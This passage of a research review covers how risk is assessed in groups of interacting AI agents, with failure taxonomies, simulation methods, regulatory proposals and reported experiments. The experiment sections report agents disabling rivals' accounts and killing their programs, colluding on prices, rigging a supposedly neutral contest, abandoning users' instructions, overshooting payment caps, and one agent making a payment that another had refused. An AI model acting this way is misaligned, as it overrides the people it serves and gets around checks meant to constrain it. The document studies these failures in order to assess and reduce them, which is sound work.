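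All three failures can appear in what Reid and colleagues call mixed motive dynamics. Most of the other failure modes Reid and colleagues list come from agents' weaknesses rather than their goals. Hammond and colleagues cover such weaknesses under seven "risk factors" that can lead to any of the three failures. One is network effects, which include spreading errors and the correlated failures of similar agents. Another is selection pressure. If travellers keep switching to whichever agent wins the most money, the most aggressive agents will spread even if nobody set out to build them. The remaining five are unequal information, unstable feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, new goals or abilities that emerge in the group, and security weaknesses that exist only between agents.

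Sorting failures by the agents' goals helps an assessor choose a remedy. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but they warn that greater ability may worsen conflict and collusion. A firm whose own agents miscoordinate can give them a common rule or buy better ones. If passengers' agents all appeal, they will stop only if appealing no longer benefits the passengers. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many published classifications of AI risks, now has a category for multi-agent risks with the same three failure modes.

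### Testing a group of agents

Before release, the main tool is simulation. Testers run the real agents, with the prompts, tools and limits they will have in use, in a virtual environment. The travel firm could build mock customer accounts, connect its three agents and simulate a week of storms. Reid and colleagues consider simulation necessary because an agent's next step depends on everything that has happened before it, so testers who send it one prompt at a time will miss what develops over many exchanges.

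Testers can also interfere with a simulation. For the manufacturer, Reid and colleagues suggest planting the same inflated figure, adding up the resulting cost of materials, overtime and transport, and measuring how long a manager takes to find the source of the problem.

Rare failures are hard to catch by repeating runs. If a group fails in one run out of 200, the chance that 100 runs show no failure is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, is more efficient. Testers might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold a fact from one, or add an agent that malfunctions. The red team should be independent of the developers or have its own incentives, since developers with a deadline have a reason not to search thoroughly.

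Before and after release, assessors can study observational data such as messages, actions and the contents of agents' memories. There is usually too much for people to read, so another language model often reads it first. Assessors then have to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones, and repeat the comparison whenever the system changes. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because its stated reasoning may not match the process that produced the action. Predictions are easier to check, so assessors can ask each agent to predict what the others will do before each step. Frequent errors suggest that the agent has a poor theory of mind.

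Testers need a baseline to interpret the results. To measure conformity, for example, they can question an agent alone, then show it wrong answers attributed to other agents and count how often it abandons a correct answer. The travel firm could compare its three agents with one agent doing all three jobs, or with the human desks they replaced. If the single agent does just as well and overspends less, the firm has little reason to keep three.

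Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation increase its exposure in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated test environment, a small pilot with real customers, and full use with monitoring. A surprise at any stage is a reason to investigate before moving on. But a successful pilot can mislead, because it often has more human supervision than the organisation intends to keep. The extra supervisors may be resolving problems that will reappear when they leave.

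### Whether a test supports the conclusion

A test is valid if it measures what the assessor intends to measure and its result justifies the decision based on it. Validity therefore depends on how people use the result as well as on the test itself. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, which the table applies to the travel firm.

| Validity | Question | At the travel firm |
|---|---|---|
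| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | It should include a storm as well as ordinary days |
| Criterion | Do the results match a trusted standard or real outcomes? | Versions that overspend in the test should also overspend in the pilot |
| Construct | Does the measure capture what matters? | Counting messages that express agreement does not show that the agents coordinate |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | Agents that share a mock budget sensibly may not do so with real customers |
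| Consequential | What happens if people rely on the test and it is wrong? | Managers may cite a good score when they dismiss the supervisor |

The main difficulty with simulations is external validity, or whether their results hold in real use. Testers usually give agents fewer tools, tidier information and less time to adapt to one another than they will have in use. Many published simulations are also simplified games, such as sharing out a fishery, and an agent that is greedy in a game may not be greedy in a real negotiation. Even rewording a prompt can change how a group behaves, so the firm may in effect release a different system from the one it tested.

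Making a simulation more realistic solves only part of the problem. With more detail, it may look more like travel firms in general, but it also becomes harder to match to a particular firm. The analyst could give simulated passengers realistic habits and still not know how many real passengers will be using agents next summer.

Reid and colleagues suggest compensating with a safety factor. If agents fail in a proportion *p* of simulated runs, the assessor plans for a failure rate of *p* × *n*, where *n* is the safety factor. If agents fail in 2% of runs and the factor is five, the firm would plan for a 10% failure rate. The assessor chooses the factor based on their confidence in the simulation, so it remains a matter of judgement. The factor also gives no protection against a failure that the simulation never produced, because multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero. Hammond and colleagues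 call for studies of how well such simulations match real use, which would give assessors a better basis for choosing the factor.

### Drawing the feedback in a smart grid

Before simulating a population, an analyst has to decide who is in it and how its members affect one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, introduces Agentology, a notation for drawing these members and their interactions. The notation is based on the assumption that systems with similar structures will produce similar emergent effects.

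A structure diagram has separate symbols for people, software that always responds the same way, and software whose responses vary. Different lines show whether one agent informs another, two agents communicate, or agents coordinate through a change in their surroundings, as cars do at traffic lights. Other symbols mark the events that trigger the system and the effects it produces.

In the smart-grid scenario, the smallest unit is a home with solar panels, which both uses and produces electricity. The home's energy agent may trade directly on the market, or the household may sign up with a "virtual power plant", which pools the electricity of many homes and trades on their behalf. The scenario also includes regional suppliers, national grid operators and cross-border links. Although the parties make separate contracts, all the electricity flows through one connected network, so a disturbance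 among traders can become a physical problem for people who never traded.

A second type of drawing, the process diagram, shows how a pattern develops. Solid arrows between boxes show the order of events, and dashed arrows show feedback. Individual agents' actions are at the bottom, and the behaviour of the whole group is above them. In the diagram for herding, a favourable energy forecast first prompts several trading agents to buy. The price rises slightly, trend-following agents buy too, and the trade press reports the rise, which other agents treat as a further reason to buy. An upward arrow leads from these four boxes to one marked "herding", and a dashed arrow leads back down to the start.

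The scenario also includes a tacit collusion loop. One company's agent tries a slightly higher price, a rival's agent follows, and the first agent learns that the increase was profitable. This loop can operate inside the herding loop, and each then strengthens the other. Agents that sell when prices look too high push in the opposite direction. If other agents send misleading signals to profit from the trend-followers, the price may swing unpredictably.

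Such a diagram helps an analyst find places to interrupt a loop, for example by slowing down trades after a sharp rise, but it can't show how strong the loop is. Suppose each extra unit that agents buy leads others to buy half a unit more. The total, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, approaches two units. If each unit leads to another 0.9, the total approaches ten, and if it leads to one or more, buying grows until something else stops it. The diagram is the same in all three cases. The scenario is also hypothetical, although *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* cites a simulation of electric-car charging in which pricing agents showed moderate tacit collusion.

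### Three layers of evaluation

Few organisations could assess an entire energy market, so an assessor may prefer to widen the assessment in steps. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers for doing this. The Google DeepMind team drew on Nancy Leveson's work in system safety, particularly the principle that context determines whether a capability causes harm.

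The main example is misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who the people are and whether the product labels its output clearly. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the news. Those effects depend on things outside the product, including whether a country has good fact-checkers.

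Evaluators can work on all the layers at once. At the travel firm, one team could check whether the complaints agent reads flight records correctly while another watches how customers and supervisors use it. A third could compare the compensation paid to passengers who have their own agents with that paid to passengers who don't. This team might find that people who write their own claims now wait longer and receive less, a harm the other two teams would not see.

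Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and very few examined human interaction or systemic impact. These wider layers are harder to study because many other things affect society at the same time, and some effects appear only after millions of people use a system. They suggest using forecasts and experience with comparable technologies until direct evidence is available.

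Later researchers have taken up the framework, though not always to assess risk in a population. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which is about how AI training should treat disagreement among data labelers, restates the three layers and the argument that testing a model alone is not enough. Practice seems to have changed more slowly, since in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described AI systems as developed and tested in isolation. The framework has no separate layer for agents that affect each other. An assessor can place their interactions under systemic impact, but might then overlook a group of three agents because it is too small to affect society.

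### Does risk belong to a system at all?

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that risk emerges from how developers, users, companies and institutions respond to one another, and changes when any of them changes. Paz therefore doesn't treat risk as an attribute of an AI system, and rejects the assumption behind the methods so far that an assessor can identify a system and say how risky it is.

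Regulation is part of these dynamics. When a government places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, companies have a reason to redesign their products to avoid the label. The rule may then move harm somewhere less visible instead of reducing it, even as more companies comply.

Paz illustrates this with an invented case. A regulator requires bias audits for AI systems that make important decisions, such as hiring. A company responds by splitting its system into a filter, a recommendation tool and a human review, each below the threshold for regulation. Auditors who look at the components separately find nothing wrong, but the combination still discriminates. Some smaller companies leave the market because they can't afford to restructure, so the large ones gain power.

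For example, suppose auditors accept any component that passes women at 80% or more of the men's rate. They would accept each of three successive components that pass women at 90% of the men's rate. Together, the three would pass women at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the men's rate, which would fail the same audit.

Paz concludes that better risk models cannot solve the problem, because the mistake lies in treating risk as an attribute. The hiring case shows only that the boundary of the assessment was badly drawn, since a regulator could catch the discrimination by auditing the whole decision, from application to job offer. Paz's argument is stronger over the longer term, because companies might respond to the new boundary as well, perhaps by moving the first filter to a recruitment agency. Paz offers an illustration of this rather than documented cases, so evidence is still needed on how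 often it happens.

The argument also leaves a practical difficulty. A company needs to know what the law requires before it releases a product, but a regulator can hardly order it to prevent harms if nobody can list them in advance.

Paz proposes treating each rule as an experiment. The regulator first maps who is involved, what incentives they have and which feedback loops could amplify harm. It then works out what might cause the harm and simulates how people and companies could respond to a proposed rule. After the rule takes effect, the regulator monitors outcomes across the whole system and revises or withdraws the rule if harm has moved elsewhere.

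A regulator might first consider allowing each of the passengers' agents only one appeal per flight. A map of the incentives would suggest that passengers will simply use several agents. A simulation could compare this rule with a small fee, refunded to passengers who win. The regulator could try the fee at two airports for three months and require travel firms to report how many claims they receive for each cancelled flight and how many valid ones they reject. If the fee mainly deterred poorer passengers with good claims, the regulator could drop it.

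So even without a complete list of harms, a regulator can require companies to keep records, report results for whole decisions, give investigators access and be able to suspend an agent quickly. These duties would also help reveal harms nobody had predicted.

But the regulator still has to choose what to measure. It would track the rejection of valid claims only because somebody had already thought of that harm, so it still needs a list of harms, though a shorter and more flexible one. Paz accepts part of this, and describes the proposal as placing risk assessment within a broader understanding of the system, not abandoning it. As with any simulation, the results may not hold in the real world, and this one has the added difficulty of predicting how companies and their lawyers will react to a new rule.

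Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Companies may put off investing in safety if they expect the rules to change, and large firms can influence each revision more easily than passengers can. Learning from experience also works best when mistakes are reversible, as when a regulator can refund an unfair appeal fee. Deaths caused by a winter blackout cannot be undone, so for harm of that kind the regulator would still need a fixed limit in place before the agents start trading.

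## Do groups of agents cause harm that tests of single agents miss?

Testing a whole population of agents costs much more than testing each agent alone, so it matters whether testing agents alone is enough. If it is, group failures must come from faults in individual agents, and fixing those faults should stop the group failures. On the opposing view, some groups will fail even though every member passes its tests, and changing how agents are connected can help where improving the agents does not.

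*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, advises organisations to test how agents behave together even if each one has already been judged safe on its own.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a single-agent test. A tester at the travel firm could give the complaints agent an ordinary claim and watch it correctly grant $80, or try the same claim on an account that already holds $80 in credits. Each test runs only one agent, but the second would reveal the overspend. However, the tester would have to think about the other agents before writing that second test.

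### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of the company's Claude models. In one experiment, working together seemed to help. Forty-five agents with identical instructions searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned parts of the code to agents that worked alone.

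Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, or fragments of text. The lone agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the group and three for the lone agents. However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the lone agents to search. Within the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found some that the other missed. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise.

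When one of those agents missed a flaw, it did not spoil anyone else's search, but agents that build one piece of software together rely on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. It tried five models and three sets of instructions, one of which appointed an agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and the games were consistently poor.

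The models differed more in how they shared the work. Programmers propose changes to a shared project as "pull requests", which take effect when somebody merges them. In groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working extensively on shared files. With the two oldest models, the share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the group grew, which nobody could measure by testing one agent.

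Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. That was harmless, but in another experiment the agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that checked the queue up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Checking often is a reasonable way for one agent to get a job through, but it fails when all the agents do it.

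#### Price competition

Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. In this setup, which economists call Bertrand competition, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so in the simplest version rivals undercut one another until almost no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

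Suppose two agents sell the same item. Each pays $10 for it, charges $16 and serves half of the 100 customers, earning $300. If one cuts its price to $15, it wins all 100 customers and earns $500, but if the other matches the cut immediately, each earns only $250. Sellers that can see and match each other's prices therefore have little reason to compete, even if nobody proposes an agreement. A test of one agent alone would show it choosing profitable prices, as its instructions required.

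#### Scattered information

The most direct comparison between single agents and groups comes from a test of shared decisions. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and the group needed those private facts to see that the other option was better. Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each model.

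With every model, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups using Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of discussions, but groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. Four voters tossing coins would give the better option at least three votes in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%, so the weakest groups did worse than chance. Nobody could have predicted from the solo scores which groups would fail. The Mythos 5 result suggests that a better model can close most of the gap between group and solo performance.

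A related test shows why fixing each agent may be difficult. One agent made a series of decisions based on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which scout was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. More suspicious agents would do better on this test. But Anthropic points out that they might do worse in the group discussions, where an agent needs to believe a lone colleague who reports an unexpected fact.

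#### Conflicting goals

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times for each model. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs.

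Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some runs one agent had locked the others out first. Some truces also left users without what they had asked for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest between the three versions of the program. In one case, the agent working in the Rust language looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then stopped following their users' instructions.

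Anthropic concludes that agents do not naturally coordinate just because they are more intelligent or because each one behaves well. Its results only partly support this. Mythos 5 was much better than the older models at sharing information and settling conflicts, so improvements to a model can reduce group failures. But Anthropic had to test the models in groups to find out which had improved.

### Failures inside simulated firms

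Ma and colleagues studied agents that work for one firm, where explicit rules make failures easier to define. They describe a risk by naming an operation that the agents carry out and a property that must still hold afterwards. When agents pay compensation, for example, one customer's total must stay within the cap. The property has the value

φ(τ, K) = 1 if it holds, and 0 if it does not,

where τ is the record of what the agents did and K is the firm's policies, permissions and relevant facts. If the evidence is insufficient, the case stays unassessed. A value of 0 counts as an interaction failure only if the record also shows how a point of interaction contributed.

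The team listed 13 such risks and built a small simulated firm, or "micro-world", for each of five of them. In the compensation micro-world, one customer, played by another AI model, contacts five service agents over 12 simulated days and asks each for money without mentioning earlier payments. The $40 cap appears in an employee handbook that the agents can search, but no software enforces it. Checking a customer's payment history takes six simulated minutes, and most agents have a target of six to ten minutes per case. Paying more also improves the customer's satisfaction score.

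In the outage case, a vice-president wrongly blames a supplier for a technical failure, and an agent must investigate and report the cause. In the discount case, a manager tentatively supports a price cut, and several agents pass this on through summaries and sales records until one emails the customer. In the staff-records case, an employee's assistant sends a question to a specialist agent that can read confidential files. In the contract case, only one of three possible reviewers can consult the company's policies.

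The table shows how often each workflow failed with ten different models, and how often it failed after a repair, using one model.

| Workflow | Failure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Several agents' payments, each within the agent's own limit, together exceed the shared cap | 47 of 60 runs (78%) | 0 of 20 |
| Outage report | The official report blames the supplier | 24 of 120 (20%) | 0 of 20 |
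| Discount | The email misstates whether the firm has approved or is considering the discount | 38 of 150 (25%) | 3 of 20 |
| Staff records | Confidential details reach the employee | 70 of 90 (78%) | 0 of 20 |
| Contract review | The contract goes to a reviewer without access to the policies | 149 of 240 (62%) | 0 of 20 (defective contract signed) |

Interaction could also stop an error. In the discount case, 94% of the first summaries left out how tentative the manager had been. Errors about the discount's status appeared at some point in 96 runs, but in 60 of those runs later agents caught them before they reached the customer.

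The contract case shows how a firm can waste an agent's ability. The legal reviewer found the most important defect in 84% of the contracts it received, but it received only 38% of them. A general analyst received 57% and found the defect in 35% of those. When Ma and colleagues relaxed the deadline for the agent that assigned the reviews, without changing the reviewers' abilities, wrongly assigned contracts fell from 23 in 30 runs to 6 in 30.

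A buyer also could not have avoided the failures by choosing the safest model, because the models ranked differently on different risks. The average correlation between their rankings on any two risks was 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order. With so few runs per model, chance would lower the correlation even if the true order were the same for every risk. Ma and colleagues simulated this effect, and the observed correlations were still lower than it would typically produce.

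#### How far the repairs helped

The team did not allow changes to the models, the tasks or the scoring, so the repairs test the prediction that a group can improve without better agents. In the compensation case, the payment software began checking each new credit against the customer's total. In the staff-records case, every request to the specialist had to include the employee's identity and a list of the details the employee could see. The outage repair required an independent check of the evidence before an agent could write the official report.

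After the repairs, the original failures occurred in only 3 of 100 runs. This is good evidence that workflow design matters, though some repairs also changed an agent's instructions. All the retests used GPT-5.6 Sol, already one of the better models at staying within the compensation cap. The contract retest used only defective contracts, and the repaired workflow referred all 20 for further review. It might refer sound contracts too, which would make it safe but not very useful.

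The retests also produced 30 other reports of problems. The team classed 14 as related risks and 14 as operational failures, and could not establish any real effect for the other two. In one recurring pattern, the finance agent refused a payment and another service agent then made it under its own authority. The repair had worked, because the total stayed within the cap, but the agents had bypassed the refusal.

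### Evidence from older algorithms

Trading and pricing programs interacted in markets long before companies began using language-model agents. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Trading conditions were already poor that day, and regulators traced the trigger to an investor's automated sale of futures (contracts to trade at a later date). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in roughly 20 minutes.

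WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would offer 900 in the next. If panic then raised the volume to 50,000, it would offer 4,500. Other traders' reactions could therefore make it sell faster.

*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes how the disruption spread to other markets within minutes as traders tried to profit from price differences. Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, concluded that there was "no one culprit". A test of the program on a calm day would have shown it selling as designed. But the program ignored price, an obvious weakness in a falling market that a careful reviewer might have found without simulating the whole market.

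#### Pricing at German petrol stations

A study of petrol stations gives clearer evidence of an effect that depends on more than one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) analysed prices at every station in Germany from 2016 to 2018. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but the economists had no record of which stations bought it.

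They inferred this from how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these three measures shifted sharply within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a better manager might both buy it and earn more. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether headquarters had encouraged adoption. They assumed that this decision did not depend on conditions at any particular station. Such a measure, called an instrument, helps separate the software's effect from a station's reasons for buying it.

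Adopting the pricing software raised the average station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 9%. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but they rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, if both did. A test of the software at one station, competing with a station where a person set the prices, would have found no harm to drivers.

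The rise began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, each was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. This fits the idea that the programs had learned undercutting was unprofitable. However, Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated the rise at 28% in an earlier draft. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (2024), they report the same pattern for areas with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

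The flash crash and the petrol study show that programs can affect one another in real markets without anyone connecting them deliberately, but not how often language-model agents will do so. The trading program followed a fixed rule, and the petrol software had one narrow task. German stations also had to report price changes in real time, which made rivals' prices easy to track. Anthropic's sellers matched prices in a similar way, but in a game.

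### The case for testing single agents

Many group failures begin with a weakness in one agent. Reid and colleagues, who argue for assessing groups, accept that many, but not all, of the failures they describe spread or amplify single-agent failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of failures in multi-agent systems, traces failures to a responsible agent and a decisive step. The agent that planned or directed the work was responsible for 18% to 29% of them. A developer who knew this could start by improving that agent.

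Even so, the original error can be hard to find. In one system in the benchmark, automated methods identified the decisive step 52% of the time when it came late in the run, but only 8% when it came early. Because the benchmark is designed to identify a responsible agent, it is poorly suited to measuring how many failures had no single source.

Some experiments described as group tests could also count as single-agent tests. Anthropic's test with the lying scout had only one real decision-maker, as did the outage case in Ma and colleagues' study. In the outage case, 37 of the 42 reviewers who opened no relevant records publicly blamed the supplier, while those who opened at least one almost never did. Teaching an agent to check the evidence before it agrees with a superior would probably prevent most of these failures.

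The compensation case is less clear. Payments exceeded the cap in 48 runs, including one that did not meet the narrower definition in the table. In 33 of the 48, the agent that pushed the total over the cap could already see the earlier payments. This looks like a fault in the agent, and a tester could reproduce it with one agent and an account already at the cap. But that agent had searched the policy in only six of the 48 runs, and the cap was in the handbook. The firm could fix this by training agents to look up the policy, including the cap in their instructions or making the payment software enforce it.

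Critics can also object that the experiments are artificial. Anthropic mostly used copies of one model in near-identical circumstances, and it expects agents in ordinary use to vary more. Ma and colleagues deliberately gave the staff-records workflow weak protections, and the customer in their compensation experiment was trying to collect as much as possible. The experiments therefore show what can go wrong under those conditions, but their failure rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary firms. They are harder to dismiss because Anthropic based the conflict over programming languages on behaviour it had seen in real use, and because the compensation agents exceeded the cap in 73% of runs even under the milder of two levels of pressure.

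Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that few firms were running such groups. Firms much more often used agents to help employees with tasks such as coding and research, where a person or a program could check the result, or to deal with customers or documents under tight restrictions. Several agents might handle a query in turn, but often only one was active at a time and it passed on the full context, which left little room for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues name ten people they consulted, so their findings are a snapshot of a fast-changing market rather than a survey.

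Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* earlier found much the same in AI companies' own products. Most of the multi-agent systems it examined needed little coordination, because the agents solved the same problem separately or worked on different parts of it. On this view, most organisations would do better to spend their money testing single agents.

### Agents that meet without a plan

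But agents can affect one another even if nobody has connected them. Two employees' assistants may edit the same document or book the same meeting room. Epoch AI's exception was Claude Code, a programming tool whose agents can interfere with one another by changing the same files. Anthropic's economic researchers found that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with activity by coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. This figure does not measure how many projects had several agents at once, but the increase makes it more likely that agents will encounter one another.

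Agents also interact in markets. The German petrol stations did not need to link their pricing programs, because each could respond to the prices the other displayed. Reid and colleagues observed that consumers' agents have begun to use companies' services. In an experiment called Project Deal, described by the blogger dgallitelli, agents acting for 69 Anthropic employees negotiated the sale of real goods with one another. The employees only gave an interview beforehand and handed over the goods. Anthropic had arranged the market, so the experiment shows that such trading is possible, but not that it is common.

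A firm may therefore have a multi-agent system without having set out to build one. To find out, it needs to check what its agents share, including files, budgets and customers. If two agents share nothing important, testing them separately may well be enough.

### A test that would settle it

The disagreement is about prediction, so the best test would compare predictions with what happens in deployed systems. An assessor would score each agent alone, use the scores to predict how often each group will fail, and record the predictions before looking at the results.

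*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for three agents that vote on an answer. It predicts the group's reliability from tests of the individual agents, allowing for common-cause failure, and checks the prediction against the votes. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in 2.8% of cases, by the same arithmetic as the travel firm's fault tree. If the majority is actually wrong in 8%, the single-agent tests have missed something, most likely errors that the agents share. Voting is a relatively easy case because a fixed rule turns the three answers into one. There is no such formula for agents that negotiate, divide up work or spend from the same budget.

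For those systems, an assessor might study 100 firms that use similar groups of customer-service agents. If the groups with the best single-agent scores had the fewest failures, and replacing a weak agent with a better one reduced failures further, the cheaper single-agent tests would be good enough for most purposes. If groups whose members all scored well still failed at very different rates, as Anthropic's groups did when they had to pool information, firms would need to test whole groups.

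The result could also fall in between. Single-agent tests might predict harm from the group well only if they include scripted colleagues or partly spent budgets. Firms could then test agents one at a time, but someone would first have to study the whole group to know which situations to include.

The experiments by Anthropic and by Ma and colleagues took place in test environments, so they don't show how often agents fail in real use. Firms may not know this either. The travel firm keeps a separate record for each agent, so it would have to add up the credits on every case to count overspends.

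## Which methods find more hazards, and can the risks be given numbers?

The travel firm can pay an analyst to look for ways overspends could happen without first counting its past ones. The analyst might use FMEA, which lists how each part can fail; a fault tree, which works back from an unwanted event; or STPA, which looks for commands that are unsafe in some circumstances. If Leveson and Thomas are right that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, the firm needs only STPA. The firm also has to decide which hazards to fix first, and safety engineers disagree about whether anyone can say how likely those hazards are.

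### Comparisons on the same system

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a system that helps a car avoid hitting the vehicle in front. The two methods gave broadly similar results. FMEA found more hazards caused by component failures, while STPA found more caused by software errors and slightly more caused by interactions between components. This counts against the claim that STPA finds everything FMEA does, but it was a single case study, and the same team completed the STPA before starting the FMEA.

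In a controlled experiment published in 2015, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to designs for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students derived a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Experienced engineers might work faster, and a longer list of requirements may not prevent more accidents.

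Reports from industry are more favourable to STPA. Kim's slides on STPA for subsea equipment describe a trial at Japan's space agency, where analysts applied STPA to an uncrewed spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree, plus some further hazards. Kim also reports that two people spent three months applying STPA to an American missile-defence system that had already passed the standard analyses. They found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment by six months to fix them.

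The missile-defence case shows that the earlier analyses had missed important flaws, but not how much of the improvement came from STPA, because a second search often finds something new whatever the method. A fairer test would have given another two people three months to repeat the FMEA.

Leveson and Thomas describe better evidence from some comparisons in which the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about. Only the analysts using STPA identified its cause. Such a test is difficult to rig because the analysts do not know what they are supposed to find. However, Leveson and Thomas developed and teach STPA, and they report this result only in general terms, without saying how many such comparisons there were.

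The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, compared several methods for analysing digital controls in nuclear plants and concluded that no single method was adequate. The methods included FMEA, fault trees, STPA and HAZOP, in which a team goes through a design asking what would happen if each quantity were, for example, "more", "less" or "late". Sandia National Laboratories then helped to develop a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees. A document on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, claims only that STPA can be more effective than the older methods for hazards with systemic causes.

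In the combined approach, the travel firm would use STPA to discover that an ordinary $80 credit can be unsafe, then add that credit to a fault tree to see which combinations exceed the $150 limit. A HAZOP team could make the same discovery by applying the word "more" to the total for each case. If the team applied the word only to each agent's payments, they would miss the overspend, as an analyst using FMEA can.

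Comparing methods by the number of hazards they find can also mislead, because analysts divide hazards up differently. One analyst might record the overspend as a single hazard, while another records a separate one for each of the three pairs of agents. The second list is longer but protects the firm no better. It would be more useful to know which method would have warned a firm about the incidents it later had.

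### Google's pilot

The best-documented use of STPA on large software systems is at Google, which first tried the method in 2020. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, December 2024) reports that engineers analysed some of the company's most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to a loss. Each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one engineer had used STPA, together with a related method for investigating accidents, on dozens of critical systems over five years.

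One analysis covered a planned program for showing road closures on Google Maps. The program would receive regular lists of closures from an outside supplier, compare each list with the previous one and send only the changes to the map. Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list, but the update never reaches the map. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the program finds no change and does not resend the update. Drivers then get directions down a closed street for as long as the closure lasts.

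The developers had thought the design was simple and ready to launch. In Google's 2025 podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls that the team found three flaws in the first hour and a half and asked for another session. Five engineers eventually examined roughly a fifth of the control structure and found seven flaws. They spent a total of about 27 hours, including the repairs, which took little work because the team only had to rewrite a design document.

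That is a good result for less than a week's work by one person, but it is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) presents the road closure as a case in which no component failed. But the problem starts with a lost update, which an engineer could list as a failure in an FMEA table. The next step is to record the failure's effect, and a careful engineer might then have noticed that the program never retries. None of Google's accounts compares STPA with an FMEA of the same design.

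Falzone and Treynor Sloss also use STPA to explain an outage in 2021. One of Google's programs reduces the computing capacity reserved for any service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received usage figures for a critical service that were far too low, and it calculated a reduction that would leave the service without enough capacity. As a precaution, the system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. The service failed when the reduction took effect.

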